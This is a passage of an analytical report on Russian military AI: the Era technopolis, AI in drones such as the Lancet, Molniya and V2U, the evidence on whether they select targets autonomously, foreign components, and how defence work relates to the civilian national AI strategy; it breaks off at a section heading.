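# Military AI in Russia and its relation to the civilian national AI strategy

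## Who develops AI for the Russian armed forces, and what is the Era technopolis?

Russia has two bodies of policy on artificial intelligence (AI). One belongs to the Ministry of Defence and the state-owned arms industry, and much of it is secret. The other is the published National AI Strategy, which President Vladimir Putin approved by decree in October 2019 and amended in February 2024. The civilian Ministry of Digital Development, Communications and Mass Media (Mintsifry) carries out most of that strategy.

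An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, though states dispute the exact definition. If a weapon has a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. A loitering munition is a drone that searches or waits over an area and then destroys itself by striking a target. Terminal guidance is steering in the last seconds before impact, and software may take it over after an operator has chosen the target. A loitering munition can therefore use software for terminal guidance and still have a human in the loop, if an operator approved the strike.

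According to *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities*, a study of Russian defence AI (Zysk, 2023), Russian military writers distinguish "automation" from "intellectualisation". Automation includes remote-controlled and semi-autonomous weapons, while intellectualisation means adding machine learning. Automation goes back to the Soviet Union, which built Perimetr, an automated command system for nuclear retaliation. Machine learning is newer in Russian weapons and much less advanced. People call both "AI", so an official who uses the term may mean either.

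### From the 2018 plan to an AI department

In March 2018 the Ministry of Defence hosted a conference with the Ministry of Education and Science, the Russian Academy of Sciences and industry, which produced ten recommendations. The participants called for a consortium for AI and big data, a fund to supply expertise on automated systems, a state system for training specialists, a national AI centre, and an AI laboratory at Era, the research campus that the Ministry of Defence was then building on the Black Sea. They also recommended wargames to study how AI would change military operations, and regular monitoring of AI progress abroad.

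Some of the conference's proposals were carried out. The laboratory at Era opened in September 2019. A National Centre for the Development of Artificial Intelligence, which may be the centre the conference proposed, followed in September 2022, but it answers to the government and helps carry out the civilian strategy.

The ministry already had a partner in the Advanced Research Foundation, which the state created in 2012 and which funds risky projects with both civilian and military uses. Its programmes include the Marker ground robot and the Udar unmanned tank. The foundation was modelled on DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, but is far smaller. It had 3.4 billion roubles in 2018, well under $100 million, while DARPA received about $3.8 billion in 2022. Inside the ministry, the Main Directorate of Innovative Development has coordinated research since 2013. By official count, it had overseen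 more than 500 projects by September 2022.

The ministry still seemed to be doing too little to put AI to practical use, and in 2021 it created a department for AI technologies under Vasily Elistratov. According to Zysk, the department keeps a database of relevant technologies, assesses them and recommends which ones the defence sector should work on. Projects that pass go to Era for testing.

The department probably dates from 2021, although Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko made it sound new when he announced in August 2024 that a specialised AI department was now in place (Defense News, 2024). Zysk had already named Elistratov as its head in 2023, so Chernyshenko was probably describing an existing office. Describing some of the department's work, Elistratov told a military forum in August 2024 that equipment sent back from Ukraine for repair was being fitted with remotely controlled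 weapon modules and automatic target tracking.

Much of the engineering happens in state-owned industry, above all at Rostec, a state corporation whose subsidiaries include the electronics holding Roselektronika, the truck maker Kamaz and the arms maker Kalashnikov. In early 2022 Roselektronika opened a laboratory for AI in radio communications, virtual reality, big data and the training of deep neural networks.

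### The Era technopolis

Era was a presidential project from the start. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Scientists in Military Uniforms* (2018), Putin told the Ministry of Defence to study the idea in September 2017, and Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu showed him a model of the campus the following February. On 25 June 2018 Putin signed Decree 364, which set out Era's goals. Era occupies 17 hectares of a former ministry resort near Anapa. In September 2018 Shoigu told the ministry's board that the research, education and production clusters were already operating, according to Interfax's *Era technopolis to boost development of military systems*, although construction was not due to finish until 2020.

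Era was meant to speed up military research. Its first head, Colonel Fedor Dedus, wanted new military hardware within three years. Nikolsky (2018) reported in *With Era Technolopolis, Russia puts the focus on futuristic research* that Russian military research usually took five to ten years, by which time advances in computing had often made the result obsolete. Mikhail Kovalchuk, the president of the Kurchatov Institute, a leading state research centre, took charge of Era's research programme.

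The ministry planned 18 laboratories and about 2,000 skilled jobs, 1,000 of them for researchers. It also assigned Era four "scientific companies" of 198 conscripts each, or 792 soldiers. The number of people who actually work there is harder to establish, because the figures in circulation come from the 2018 plans.

Since 2013 the armed forces have run scientific companies, which draft university students and post them to research facilities for their military service. By 2018 some 2,000 recruits had served in the 12 existing companies, and the ministry credited them with more than 127 patents and over 700 mathematical models, programs and algorithms. About 17 per cent went on to work for defence contractors. But former conscripts complained online of updating obsolete software, being put into volunteer uniforms to staff the ministry's arms fairs, and losing hours to commuting. Era, by contrast,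 had housing and laboratories on one site.

Basic pay for civilians was 21,000 to 37,000 roubles a month, then worth $350 to $600. Bonuses could raise that to about $2,500, but only for the best performers after years of successful work. Nikolsky was doubtful and compared Era to a *sharashka*, one of the Soviet design bureaus where imprisoned engineers worked, pointing out that Era's staff, unlike the prisoners, could leave for private firms. Era's location was pleasant and close to several testing ranges, but far from Russia's established research centres.

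Era's research fields have grown in number and now include robotics, information security, small spacecraft, pattern recognition, underwater acoustic detection, targeting for precision weapons, automated control, and "weapons based on new physical principles", a Russian category that covers directed energy. Andrei Morozov, Era's deputy head for science and education, has said that almost all of this work uses AI, as a means rather than an end. One project is a search-and-rescue drone whose software can also pick out people who "pose a threat to society", such as terrorists. The Kulibin centre, a workshop complex, turns designs from Era and its partners into prototypes and small batches, using 3D printing in plastic, metal and ceramics.

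For machine vision, Era uses Platform-GNS, a Russian software environment in which developers prepare datasets and train and deploy neural networks. An aviation research centre wrote the software and gives it free to defence firms, Ministry of Defence bodies and educational institutions. A specialised version, Avtomat, recognises ground targets from the air and runs on Russian processors. *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the platform in some detail.

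Firms join Era under a special legal regime set out in a law of July 2022. *Using the potential of territories with a special regime of entrepreneurial activities* (Chereshneva, 2024) analyses this regime. Only a Russian legal entity doing scientific and technological work for defence or state security can join. The firm signs an agreement on joint activities and enters a register, after which it needs consent for any business outside the Era project. It may not pass its workplace at Era to anyone else. In return, it can receive grants and free or cheap services, and since January 2025 participants have been entitled to a ten-year exemption from value-added tax and corporate income tax. The campus is a military unit with controlled access, where contract soldiers and conscripts serve under ordinary military regulations.

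The Era Foundation is a company separate from the Era technopolis. Its sole founder is Promsvyazbank, the state's designated bank for the arms industry, and its task is to find and finance new technology from private companies and universities. In August 2024 it chose eight projects to fund for mass production, including an unmanned boat, a remote-controlled turret, various drones and a drone-detection system. It is unclear how much AI any of them contains, though the turret's name implies that a person controls it.

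By then the war had shifted Era towards quick, practical work. At a meeting there in June 2024, officials displayed weapons from the "people's" arms industry, the small makers who supply the front. *«Время на доработку — считанные дни»* (www1.ru, 2024) reports Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov as saying that requirements for drones and infantry equipment changed constantly and that reworking a design took a matter of days, far less than Dedus's three years.

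It is hard to judge from outside what Era has completed. Public information is most detailed on its founding, legal status and research themes, with little on weapons that began there and reached the troops. For 2025 and 2026, it covers the new tax status and the use of Platform-GNS but includes little about results, which could be due to secrecy as easily as failure.

The staffing problem that Era was supposed to solve is better documented. Pavel Luzin of the Center for European Policy Analysis told Defense News that the best graduates tend to avoid the ministry's scientific institutes, and that the ministry is unlikely to develop AI weapons effectively by itself. He thinks officials have responded by building up a second track through Rostec companies and the Era Foundation. CSIS similarly judges that the ministry's Soviet-era institutes still do well with missiles and electronic warfare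 but lack the people and methods for modern software. Era offered graduates a laboratory by the sea and a modest salary. The state later chose a bank-owned company to find and finance outside inventors, which suggests that the campus alone was not enough.

### What the ministry wants AI to do

The oldest ambition is a single automated command system linking sensors, headquarters and weapons, which the ministry has been trying to build since the early 2000s. Russian military writers say AI should process the sensor data and forecast how a battle will go (the depth and tempo of an advance, the likely losses) so that staff can compare courses of action, with the commander still making the decision.

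The two jobs depend on different technologies, which Russian specialists rate on a scale of technology readiness from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (systems proven in operation). CSIS reports that they put computer vision and the processing of other sensor signals at 6 to 9, and language processing at 1 to 3. These specialists are insiders with an interest in the outcome, but the gap is plausible. Drones supply plenty of video, and a strike quickly shows whether the software recognised its target. Military documents are harder to interpret, and no certified military-grade tool for analysing them is in use. This matters because drafting, presenting and approving documents takes up more than 55 per cent of the time commanders spend planning and running operations.

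The grand system has not arrived. A tactical version went into production by 2018 and then disappointed in the field, with unreliable data links and little resistance to jamming. Its successor, Svod, was to begin trials with units in autumn 2025. Meanwhile troops have taken up smaller tools, often the work of volunteers, and the best documented is a pair of programs, Glaz and Groza ("eye" and "thunderstorm"), whose developer remains unknown. They turn a drone image into artillery fire in a few steps:

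1. A drone operator running Glaz on the remote controller finds a target, puts the crosshair on it and marks it with one click.
2. Glaz works out the coordinates from the drone's telemetry and sends them to a teammate whose tablet runs Groza.
3. Groza calculates the shot from stored firing tables and gives the fire direction officer the range, deflection and elevation.
4. The officer passes these to the gun crew.
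5. When the first round lands, the operator moves the crosshair to the point of impact, and Groza computes the correction.

The time from detection to impact has fallen from hours to a few minutes. Very little of this requires AI. One person finds the target, another sends the order, and software calculates the geometry and ballistics. Machine vision would be used in the first step, to spot the target for the operator.

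The ministry needs labelled data for that, and in mid-2025 Defence Minister Andrei Belousov, Shoigu's successor, ordered a single database of the losses that drones inflict. Staff showed him the database that August. Each operator's footage carries a personal number, which makes it harder to inflate results and lets instructors follow a pilot's progress. The ministry also uses the stored video to train AI models. This account comes from a ministry video that CSIS considers probable propaganda, so it is better evidence of what the ministry is building than of how well it works. In early 2025, Russian military scholars estimated that Russia was 1.5 to 2 years behind Ukraine in software for managing drones.

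Air defence suits automation because crews may have only seconds to respond to a missile. Developers are working on AI for the S-500 air-defence system that would assess threats and predict the damage from a ballistic missile attack. Sergei Smyslov, a Russian defence industry expert, expects the industry to favour fast-moving products "where errors are not so critical", and he counts missile defence, artillery shells and aerial drones among them. Errors are less critical when the target is an incoming warhead, but misidentifying an aircraft could kill its crew.

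In June 2026 Belousov told war correspondents that bringing AI into the military was one of the ministry's priority projects. RIA Novosti's *Белоусов заявил о приоритетности проекта по внедрению ИИ в военную сферу* (2026) quotes him as saying that drones mainly use AI to recognise images and lock on to targets, and to navigate. He added that the ministry was rolling out a hardware and software system to all drone units and filling it with data, which sounds like the next stage of the 2025 database. He also mentioned air defence as one of seven projects due by the end of the year, a deadline that was still a few weeks away in early December 2026.

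### The armament plan and the drone branch

Long-term money for weapons comes through the State Armament Programme, a classified ten-year plan for developing and buying them. In August 2024 officials said that a new plan would have a section on AI with its own budget line, but they gave no figure. The plan was still unfinished in September 2025, although Defense News described it as unveiled. That month Putin opened a session of his Military-Industrial Commission in Perm by listing the items for discussion, which included progress on drafting a new programme and finding the resources for it, according to President of Russia's *Meeting of the Military-Industrial Commission* (2025). The AI section may well matter a great deal, but its size and contents are not yet public.

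In December 2022, ten months into the full-scale war in Ukraine, Putin told the Defence Ministry's board that the most effective weapons were those that worked fast and almost automatically. He also wanted information from drones to reach every soldier.

The forces that would use such weapons have grown quickly. On 1 March 2025 the ministry set up a headquarters for the Unmanned Systems Forces, a new branch for drone warfare in the air, on the ground and at sea. The branch works alongside Rubicon, a centre founded in 2024 that tests drones, trains crews and fights at the front. Colonel Sergey Ishtuganov, the branch's deputy head, has said that drones carry out up to 80 per cent of Russian fire missions.

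Planning documents set a target of 78,800 recruits for the branch by the end of 2026, according to *Russia’s Unmanned Systems Forces Become Wildcard in Moscow’s Military Modernization* (Parfonov, 2026). About 58,000 would be students, veterans of aviation units and women, and the other 20,800 would be conscripts and serving soldiers who move to contracts. Recruiters also look for competitive gamers and model aircraft enthusiasts, and 32 universities train drone operators. The recruitment target suggests that the ministry expects to need human pilots for some time, whatever it hopes to gain from target recognition.

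The branch is eventually meant to have nearly 210,000 personnel, with at least 204 drone battalions inside army brigades, regiments and bases by 2028. In March 2026, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, projected that it would reach 101,000 by 1 April, though this estimate comes from one side in the war. Some units have formed ahead of schedule, but the 2025–2026 budget does not include the 77.7 billion roubles (about $900 million) needed for the second phase of the expansion.

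## How autonomous are the weapons that Kalashnikov and other Russian firms make?

In July 2017 Kalashnikov announced a "fully automated combat module", a weapon mount whose neural network could identify targets and make decisions. The company's communications director, Sofiya Ivanova, said it would be shown at that summer's Army-2017 arms fair, according to TASS's *Kalashnikov gunmaker develops combat module based on artificial intelligence* (2017). In August the director general, Alexei Krivoruchko, said the module would fit any equipment and that he hoped for serial production in 2018. Defense Mirror's *Kalashnikov To Begin Production Of Combat Module Using Neural Network Technologies* (2017) quotes him as saying that he could not show everything openly, but "the technology is used successfully".

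There is no public evidence that the module ever reached troops. The weapon modules that Elistratov described seven years later, in 2024, were still remotely controlled. Kalashnikov's AI has instead been used in war in the drones of its affiliate ZALA Aero.

### The Lancet and "Ira"

ZALA makes reconnaissance drones, some of them for civilian agencies, and the Lancet, Russia's main loitering munition. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (April 2026) gives the fullest public account of how a Lancet attack works. A reconnaissance drone finds a possible target and sends video to a ground station. The crew there selects the target, works out its coordinates and passes them to the Lancet with a few images, either before launch or before the final approach. The Lancet then attacks the target the crew chose, so it has a human in the loop.

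Software matters most in the last seconds of flight. One Lancet operator told an interviewer that during the final approach he can switch on a function called "Ira", which "takes over and does the job", even against fast-moving armoured vehicles. By his account, he picks the vehicle first and decides when to hand over the steering. It is unclear whether he can take the steering back.

CSIS found the name Ira, spelled IRRA, in descriptions of ZALA's civilian drones. IRRA runs on the drone, where it scans live video from optical and thermal cameras, marks anything unusual (such as a fire hotspot, the edge of a flood, or damage to energy infrastructure) and sends the location to the ground station. CSIS concludes that the military and civilian drones probably share one software architecture. That is plausible for two product lines from the same company, but the evidence is largely the shared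 name. IRRA is advertised as finding and locating things, whereas Ira steers a munition into something that may be moving, so the two could share their image recognition and little else.

A modernised Lancet reportedly has better sensors and neural networks retrained on more data, and can aim at weak points on particular vehicles. ZALA would have needed many images of Ukrainian and Western equipment to train it to do this. The company has also credited Lancets with hitting fast Ukrainian naval drones, including the Magura V7. Ukrainian specialists who studied the available footage told CSIS they doubted that software flew the final approach, because the manoeuvres looked like a human operator's. Video is weak evidence either way, but ZALA has a product to promote, and a skilled operator could have made the same hit.

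### Kronshtadt's missing swarms

Kronshtadt, a private company that builds the large Orion and Sirius drones, promised much more autonomy. In 2021 it showed a new Orion operator's workstation meant to take over more of the crew's work, partly by drawing a three-dimensional picture of the terrain and of objects hard to see in the raw video. It also presented Grom, a combat drone that would direct a swarm of up to ten smaller ones. A human operator would plan the mission and designate targets, while the software would fly the drones, divide the tasks among them and let one take over from another in flight.

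Two years later Kronshtadt brought in another drone maker to develop swarm software, which CSIS takes as a sign that Kronshtadt's own efforts had failed. Grom was still in development in 2024. CSIS found no public evidence that Russia has used such a swarm in combat, and the members of the Ukrainian military it asked could not confirm any use. Russia has been quick to test unfinished weapons in Ukraine, so it probably has no such swarm ready to test.

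Orion has turned out to be fairly conventional. Ukrainian forces have shot down many Orions, and specialists who examined the wreckage did not find the onboard computing that advanced AI would normally need. A person flies the aircraft with limited automated help. By August 2025, industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy because it had lost a strategic investor and faced mounting debts and lawsuits from subcontractors.

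Kronshtadt's more useful AI product may be Mushtra-E, a ground-based system that retrains recognition networks on imagery from a unit's own drones so that the networks keep working as conditions at the front change. Kronshtadt developed it with GosNIIAS, the aviation institute that made the Platform-GNS software Era uses. How widely the armed forces use Mushtra-E is unclear.

### Molniya and the locked target

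Volunteer engineers first developed the Molniya ("lightning") in their garages. It is unrelated to the small drones of the same name in Kronshtadt's swarm plans. Reports of its use at the front began in May 2024. The state then paid to expand production and put a company called Sudoplatov in charge of it.

A Molniya operator finds a target on the video feed and locks on to it. Software then follows the target and corrects the drone's course during the final approach, even if jamming cuts the link. The software tracks a moving shape that stands out from the background without classifying it, so it would follow a tractor as well as a tank. Only the operator can judge whether the object is a lawful target, and must do so before locking on. Nobody can call the drone off once the link is lost.

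According to CSIS, the Molniya reportedly cost about $300 at first, rising to about $5,000 for a reconnaissance version with better optics and a satellite link, while common estimates put a Lancet at around $50,000. In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets. Even at $5,000 each, the Molniyas would have cost roughly $11 million, compared with $20 million for the Lancets. Every mass-produced Molniya now has basic AI functions, so the most widely used AI in Russian strike drones may well be among the simplest.

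Kalashnikov has since turned to the same pool of amateur designers. In August 2025 it partnered with Project Archangel, a volunteer network that the entrepreneur Mikhail Filippov founded in 2022. Archangel has trained thousands of soldiers, reservists and civilians to fly drones, at centres in about 20 Russian cities and in occupied parts of Ukraine. The partners assess designs from independent developers, select some for mass production and help train operators and instructors. It is unclear how many of those designs involve AI.

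### Does the V2U choose its own targets?

The V2U is a loitering munition whose manufacturer is not publicly known. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, the HUR, first noticed it at a public event in Kazan in September 2024, and Russian forces were using it in combat by February 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). In June 2025 the HUR said the drone could "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence". CSIS agrees and judges that Russia has probably fielded a fully autonomous system, largely because the drones lacked a radio link and because of how they behaved in the air.

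V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 carried mobile-network modems, but those from October and November had no modem or other outside link. The change may have come slightly earlier. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as "Flash" who now advises the defence ministry, had reported at least three V2Us without modems by September, according to Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication*.

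No operator could have redirected or stopped those drones after launch, but a person could still have chosen their targets by loading a fixed target before take-off. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026) points out that Tomahawk cruise missiles were already navigating by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain in the 1980s. People had picked those missiles' targets in advance.

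The evidence from the drones' behaviour comes from an attack in May 2025 on Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region. Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us circled above the village, then dived towards vehicles near a branch of the parcel company Nova Poshta and people at a market. CSIS interprets this as drones leaving their planned mission and selecting targets as a group. But the attack came before the earliest reports of V2Us without modems, which certainly had no operator. At the time, an operator could still fly a V2U by hand, watching through its camera over a Ukrainian mobile network, and might have chosen the market.

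Other analysts were more cautious about the incident. Long War Journal reasoned that if the drones did pick out civilians by themselves, their software might distinguish poorly between civilian and military targets, or its developers might have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because soldiers on both sides drive them. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* found the targeting hard to assess because nobody outside Russia knew what the developers had trained the drone to attack. Soldiers' cars are harder to identify as military targets than armoured vehicles are, because they look like civilian cars.

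In June 2025, the general view was still sceptical. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from the Institute for the Study of War, argued that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target, and generally needed some communication with that operator. V2U drones without modems soon made the point about communication out of date.

Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency* reports that in February 2026 Beskrestnov found a V2U that again had a modem. It was a mesh modem, a radio that lets each drone relay signals for the others and allows real-time control. Russia had been fitting similar modems to several other drones. So the V2U has not moved steadily away from human control, and Russian units may be using it both with and without an operator.

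In September 2026 Beskrestnov said that most of the data on downed drones was encrypted, but that the readable data from Molniyas included the names of objects the neural network had learned to recognise, such as tanks, cars, railways and locomotives. He said it had also learned what Nova Poshta looks like. RT's *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»* (2026) repeats these remarks, which he made to Ukrainian media. If the V2Us over Velykyi Burluk had a similar list, they may have dived towards a parcel office because it matched a category that a person had chosen, but nobody has shown that they had one. Beskrestnov added that the V2U's storage had grown from 128 gigabytes to as much as 4 terabytes, and inferred that its AI models were growing too, though the extra space could equally hold terrain images.

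### The Zaporizhzhia strike

The best evidence so far that a Russian drone chose its own target concerns a new version of the Molniya. On 3 July 2026 Beskrestnov said that Russia had begun using autonomous Molniyas in large numbers around the city of Zaporizhzhia (Levytska, 2026, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*). Three days later a Molniya flying towards a petrol station there hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men.

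According to Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators cited in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), people had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, and once close it picked its exact target by itself, most likely the propane tanks. It had no antenna. Its small Nvidia computer was unencrypted, so the investigators could see the terrain images it used to stay on course and code showing which kinds of object it had been trained to attack, including propane tanks. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that the drone was one of a group of about six, none of which was transmitting.

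This goes beyond the V2U evidence because the missing radio link and the target-recognition code come from the same attack. It still depends heavily on Ukrainian officials. They showed reporters two other drones from the attacks on the city, and Meduza notes that the wreckage of the fatal one does not appear in the article. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its Jetson Orin model, but this does not establish what the software did. Because the drone crashed into a wall, its intended target has to be inferred from the code.

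If the investigators are right, the drone was an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, since nobody approved the attack on the tank. But its autonomy was narrow. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called it "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". A person decided to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city, which put the three civilians in danger whichever tank the software selected.

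Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killing civilians. It is less clear how common such drones are. Beskrestnov wrote of mass deployment, while Ukrainian officials spoke of tests that had been going on since May and had also targeted recruitment centres. Both could be true if Russia is testing on a large scale. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says Ukraine is also testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. There are no reports of deaths from them.

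### What Russians say about it

Defence Minister Andrei Belousov told his ministry's board on 17 December 2025 that deliveries of drones with "automatic target acquisition and autonomous navigation" had begun that year and would grow exponentially in 2026, according to TASS's *Introduction of AI technologies in military requires special attention* (2025). This could describe autonomous weapons, or drones like the ordinary Molniya, which acquires a target once an operator has pointed it out. Belousov's remarks to war correspondents in June 2026 fit either reading.

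His deputy, Yunus-bek Yevkurov, was more explicit while inspecting troops in the Nizhny Novgorod region that August. He said the forces were paying special attention to AI modules that find and strike targets by themselves, according to Sputnik's *俄军加大使用自行打击目标的带有人工智能无人机* (2026). He had just mentioned interceptor drones, so some of those targets may have been other aircraft. Earlier that month, a commander with the call sign Balu claimed that his side's AI drones pick out Ukrainian uniforms, according to RT's *Командир Балу* (2026). In October, Vyacheslav Pshikhopov, the head of a robotics institute, said one advantage of AI is that a drone can decide without waiting for its operator's commands, according to Zvezda's *Директор НИИ робототехники объяснил, как ИИ ускорил поражение целей дронами* (2026).

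RT, a state outlet, agreed with Beskrestnov's remarks about Russia's lead. The specialists it consulted praised Russia's results and expected AI drones to become routine in the army, and one said Russia had long used such technology. None of this is independent confirmation, since Russian officials and state media gain from making the weapons sound formidable, and Beskrestnov may want Ukraine to spend more on its own weapons.

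Developers are also trying to automate longer-range weapons. Molfar and AIN describe Russian work on jet-powered drones and cruise missiles that would search for and strike targets without human involvement, and Ukrainian intelligence has reported that the first such weapons have appeared. In 2023 the co-founder of Albatros, a smaller firm that makes drones, told the Ministry of Defence about talks with the AI developer Stanislav Ashmanov's team on a guidance system for first-person-view drones, which a pilot normally steers through an onboard camera.

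### Where the electronics come from

Most of these functions run on foreign hardware. In January 2026 the HUR's public database of foreign parts from Russian weapons had more than 5,350 entries. From these, CSIS identified 705 components that came from drones and could support onboard AI: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors. Companies headquartered in the United States made more than half of the 705, including about 69 per cent of the memory units, 57 per cent of the processors and 38 per cent of the sensors. Swiss companies made over a fifth of the processors, and Chinese companies made less than 9 per cent of all the components.

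Because the database covers foreign parts, the study cannot show what share of a drone's electronics is Russian. It also counts every processor that could run AI, whether or not the drone used it for AI, so a long list of chips does not prove that a weapon is autonomous. The maker's nationality does not identify the seller either, since China makes few of these components but has become the main channel through which restricted chips reach Russia. Nvidia does not sell the Jetson Orin in Russia, but the computer costs a few hundred dollars and is widely available from resellers.

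## How separate is military AI from the civilian national strategy?

Military AI is formally mostly separate from the civilian strategy. The National AI Strategy deals mainly with the economy, public services and research, and the Ministry of Defence makes its own plans. But some companies sell to both military and civilian markets, universities supply people to both sectors, and the defence minister has sat on a presidential commission for AI since February 2026.

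### The civilian track

Putin approved the national AI strategy on 10 October 2019 in Decree 490, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation*. He told the government to provide money for the strategy in each budget from 2020 to 2030 and to create a federal project called "Artificial Intelligence", a funded state programme with targets and deadlines. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the strategy itself had vague measures of progress, no budget and no means of enforcement.

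The Ministry of Economic Development was in charge of the civilian strategy at first. Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that had helped draft the strategy, agreed to write a road map for the AI industry, according to the ministry's notice *Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Sberbank's chairman, German Gref, co-chaired the government's AI subcommittee with the economic development minister. The bank also joined Yandex, Mail.ru, the telecoms company MTS, the oil company Gazprom Neft and the state's direct investment fund in an industry association, the AI Alliance. None of these organisations is an arms maker, and the notice describes no role for the Ministry of Defence.

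Mintsifry has since taken the lead. In 2025 it and the AI Alliance drew up a concept for regulating AI until 2030. A law signed in July 2026, 243-FZ, makes Mintsifry the authorised body for AI, according to the Moscow city news agency's *Госдума приняла закон о поддержке развития ИИ* (2026). Under that law, the president approves the national strategy, and the government decides on state support and on where organisations must use Russian models. Mintsifry analyses the field, proposes rules and incentives, and advises other state bodies, according to the law firm Firm.One's *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026). Other ministries and the central bank also have their own powers.

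The federal project now belongs to a larger national project on the data economy. CSIS gives these baselines and targets for the strategy as amended in 2024:

| Measure | Baseline | Target for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 0.073 exaflop | 1 exaflop |
| Annual market for AI services | 12 billion roubles (2022) | 60 billion roubles |
| AI specialists graduating each year | 3,048 (2022) | 15,500 |
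| Annual corporate investment in AI | 123 billion roubles | 850 billion roubles |

An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. By 2030 the government also wants 80 per cent of the workforce to have basic AI skills, 95 per cent of priority industries to be highly ready for AI, and Russian researchers to publish 450 leading conference papers and 450 journal articles a year. The federal project separately aims to provide at least 100 public services without people having to apply. These are all civilian measures, though some of the graduates and computers could end up in military work.

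### Defence in the text of the strategy

CSET found no direct mention of AI for national defence in the 2019 strategy and considered this a significant omission, since the Russian military was already working on robotics and automated command. The words "defence" and "military" do not appear in the decree. However, paragraph 23 makes national security one of the goals of developing AI, together with law and order, living standards and economic competitiveness. An official could cite that paragraph to justify a defence project under the strategy.

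Paragraph 19 of the national strategy rules out using AI for "intentionally inflicting harm on individuals and legal entities", and anyone carrying out the strategy must observe this principle. Taken literally, it would forbid developing an AI weapon under the strategy, but it probably restrains nobody because there is no means of enforcing it.

Paragraph 3 gives the strategy some influence over the arms industry by making it a basis for the AI-related planning documents of state corporations such as Rostec. The research priorities are also broad enough for military use. They include algorithms modelled on bee swarms and ant hills, and the strategy treats robotics and the control of unmanned vehicles as fields related to AI.

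CSIS describes the amended strategy of February 2024 as dual-use, serving both civilian and military purposes, and says it treats AI as a driver of national security as well as growth and quality of life. But the main parts CSIS lists are computing, support for developers, research, training and adoption by industry. CSIS also writes that Russia adapts foreign algorithms for defence, but this is a judgement about Russian practice, not about the strategy's text. The 2024 changes seem to have made the strategy more ambitious without turning it into a military plan.

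### Why the tracks look separate

Public money for civilian AI comes largely through the federal project, which has published targets, while money for weapons comes largely through the classified State Armament Programme. In 2019 Putin put a government commission on digital development in charge of coordinating the civilian strategy. The Ministry of Defence has its own AI department and answers on armament to Putin's Military-Industrial Commission.

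Secrecy is fairly weak evidence that military AI is separate from the civilian strategy, because the Ministry of Defence's published documents would probably look much the same if it were using civilian data centres or hiring graduates of the federal project's courses.

The history of the weapons is more persuasive. The Molniya came from volunteers, and its self-targeting version ran on an off-the-shelf computer, so neither seems to have depended on the federal project. Russia could fall short of many of its civilian AI goals and still field more drones with simple AI.

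### Where they meet

By contrast, CSIS considers Russia's investments in AI and unmanned systems, most of them described as civilian or dual-use, "highly likely to translate directly into military capabilities". Some of the links behind this judgement are well documented, but others are inferred.

Era's scientific companies and the universities that train drone operators are documented routes into defence. It is less clear how many of the 15,500 AI specialists a year would go into defence, since most will probably have better-paid options.

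Dual-use companies such as ZALA are another documented link. CSIS argues that Russia has been most successful at integrating AI in such companies because they can collect more varied data, test software in daily use and retrain it. This makes sense for ZALA if its civilian and military drones share software. It fits the Molniya drone less well, since its first designers had no civilian product to learn from.

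CSIS relies more on inference about computing. It expects the planned exaflop of computing power to support both civilian and defence applications, which is plausible because a data centre can train models for either, but it names no military project that uses this capacity. Small recognition networks need far less computing than large language models, so a shortage of data centres would probably hold back the ministry's plans for automated staff work before it held back drones.

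There is also some evidence that military and civilian AI share software. According to CSIS, Russian developers adapt foreign models with downloadable weights, including Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek, for both government and military use. This conflicts with Putin's demand in November 2025 that defence, the security services and public administration use only sovereign Russian AI.

### The civilian drone project

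The national project for unmanned aircraft comes closest to linking military AI with the civilian strategy. Its stated aim is a civilian and dual-use drone industry that covers everything from design to operation by 2030, with Russian drones taking 70 per cent of the national market. The project includes 48 research and production centres, training for engineers and operators, and subsidies, leasing and state orders to create demand. It also supports work on autonomy, navigation and communications.

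A draft strategy for unmanned aviation projects production of about 130,000 drones a year by 2030 and 350,000 by 2035. About 220 organisations already make drone components, and the draft projects about 200 more. It also forecasts demand for nearly a million drone specialists by 2030, most of them operators and technicians.

The draft was clearly written for military as well as civilian users, since some of its technical aims are hard to explain by civilian needs alone. CSIS reports that certification under the draft should cover both military and civilian requirements, and that the research priorities include swarm control and navigation that works under electronic warfare. The navigation work has some civilian value too, because the jamming that Russian forces use against Ukrainian drones also affects civilian drones in Russia.

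Factories and test ranges built under this project could serve the armed forces, and a trained operator can move from inspecting pipelines to flying reconnaissance. But a civilian drone does not necessarily add to military strength, because a large agricultural drone and a cheap strike drone need different airframes and production lines. CSIS also thinks that another state programme, a planned network of 292 satellites for internet access, could give drones resilient communications, as Starlink has done for Ukraine's naval drones. Military use of the satellites is a plausible inference.

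### A presidential commission with the defence minister

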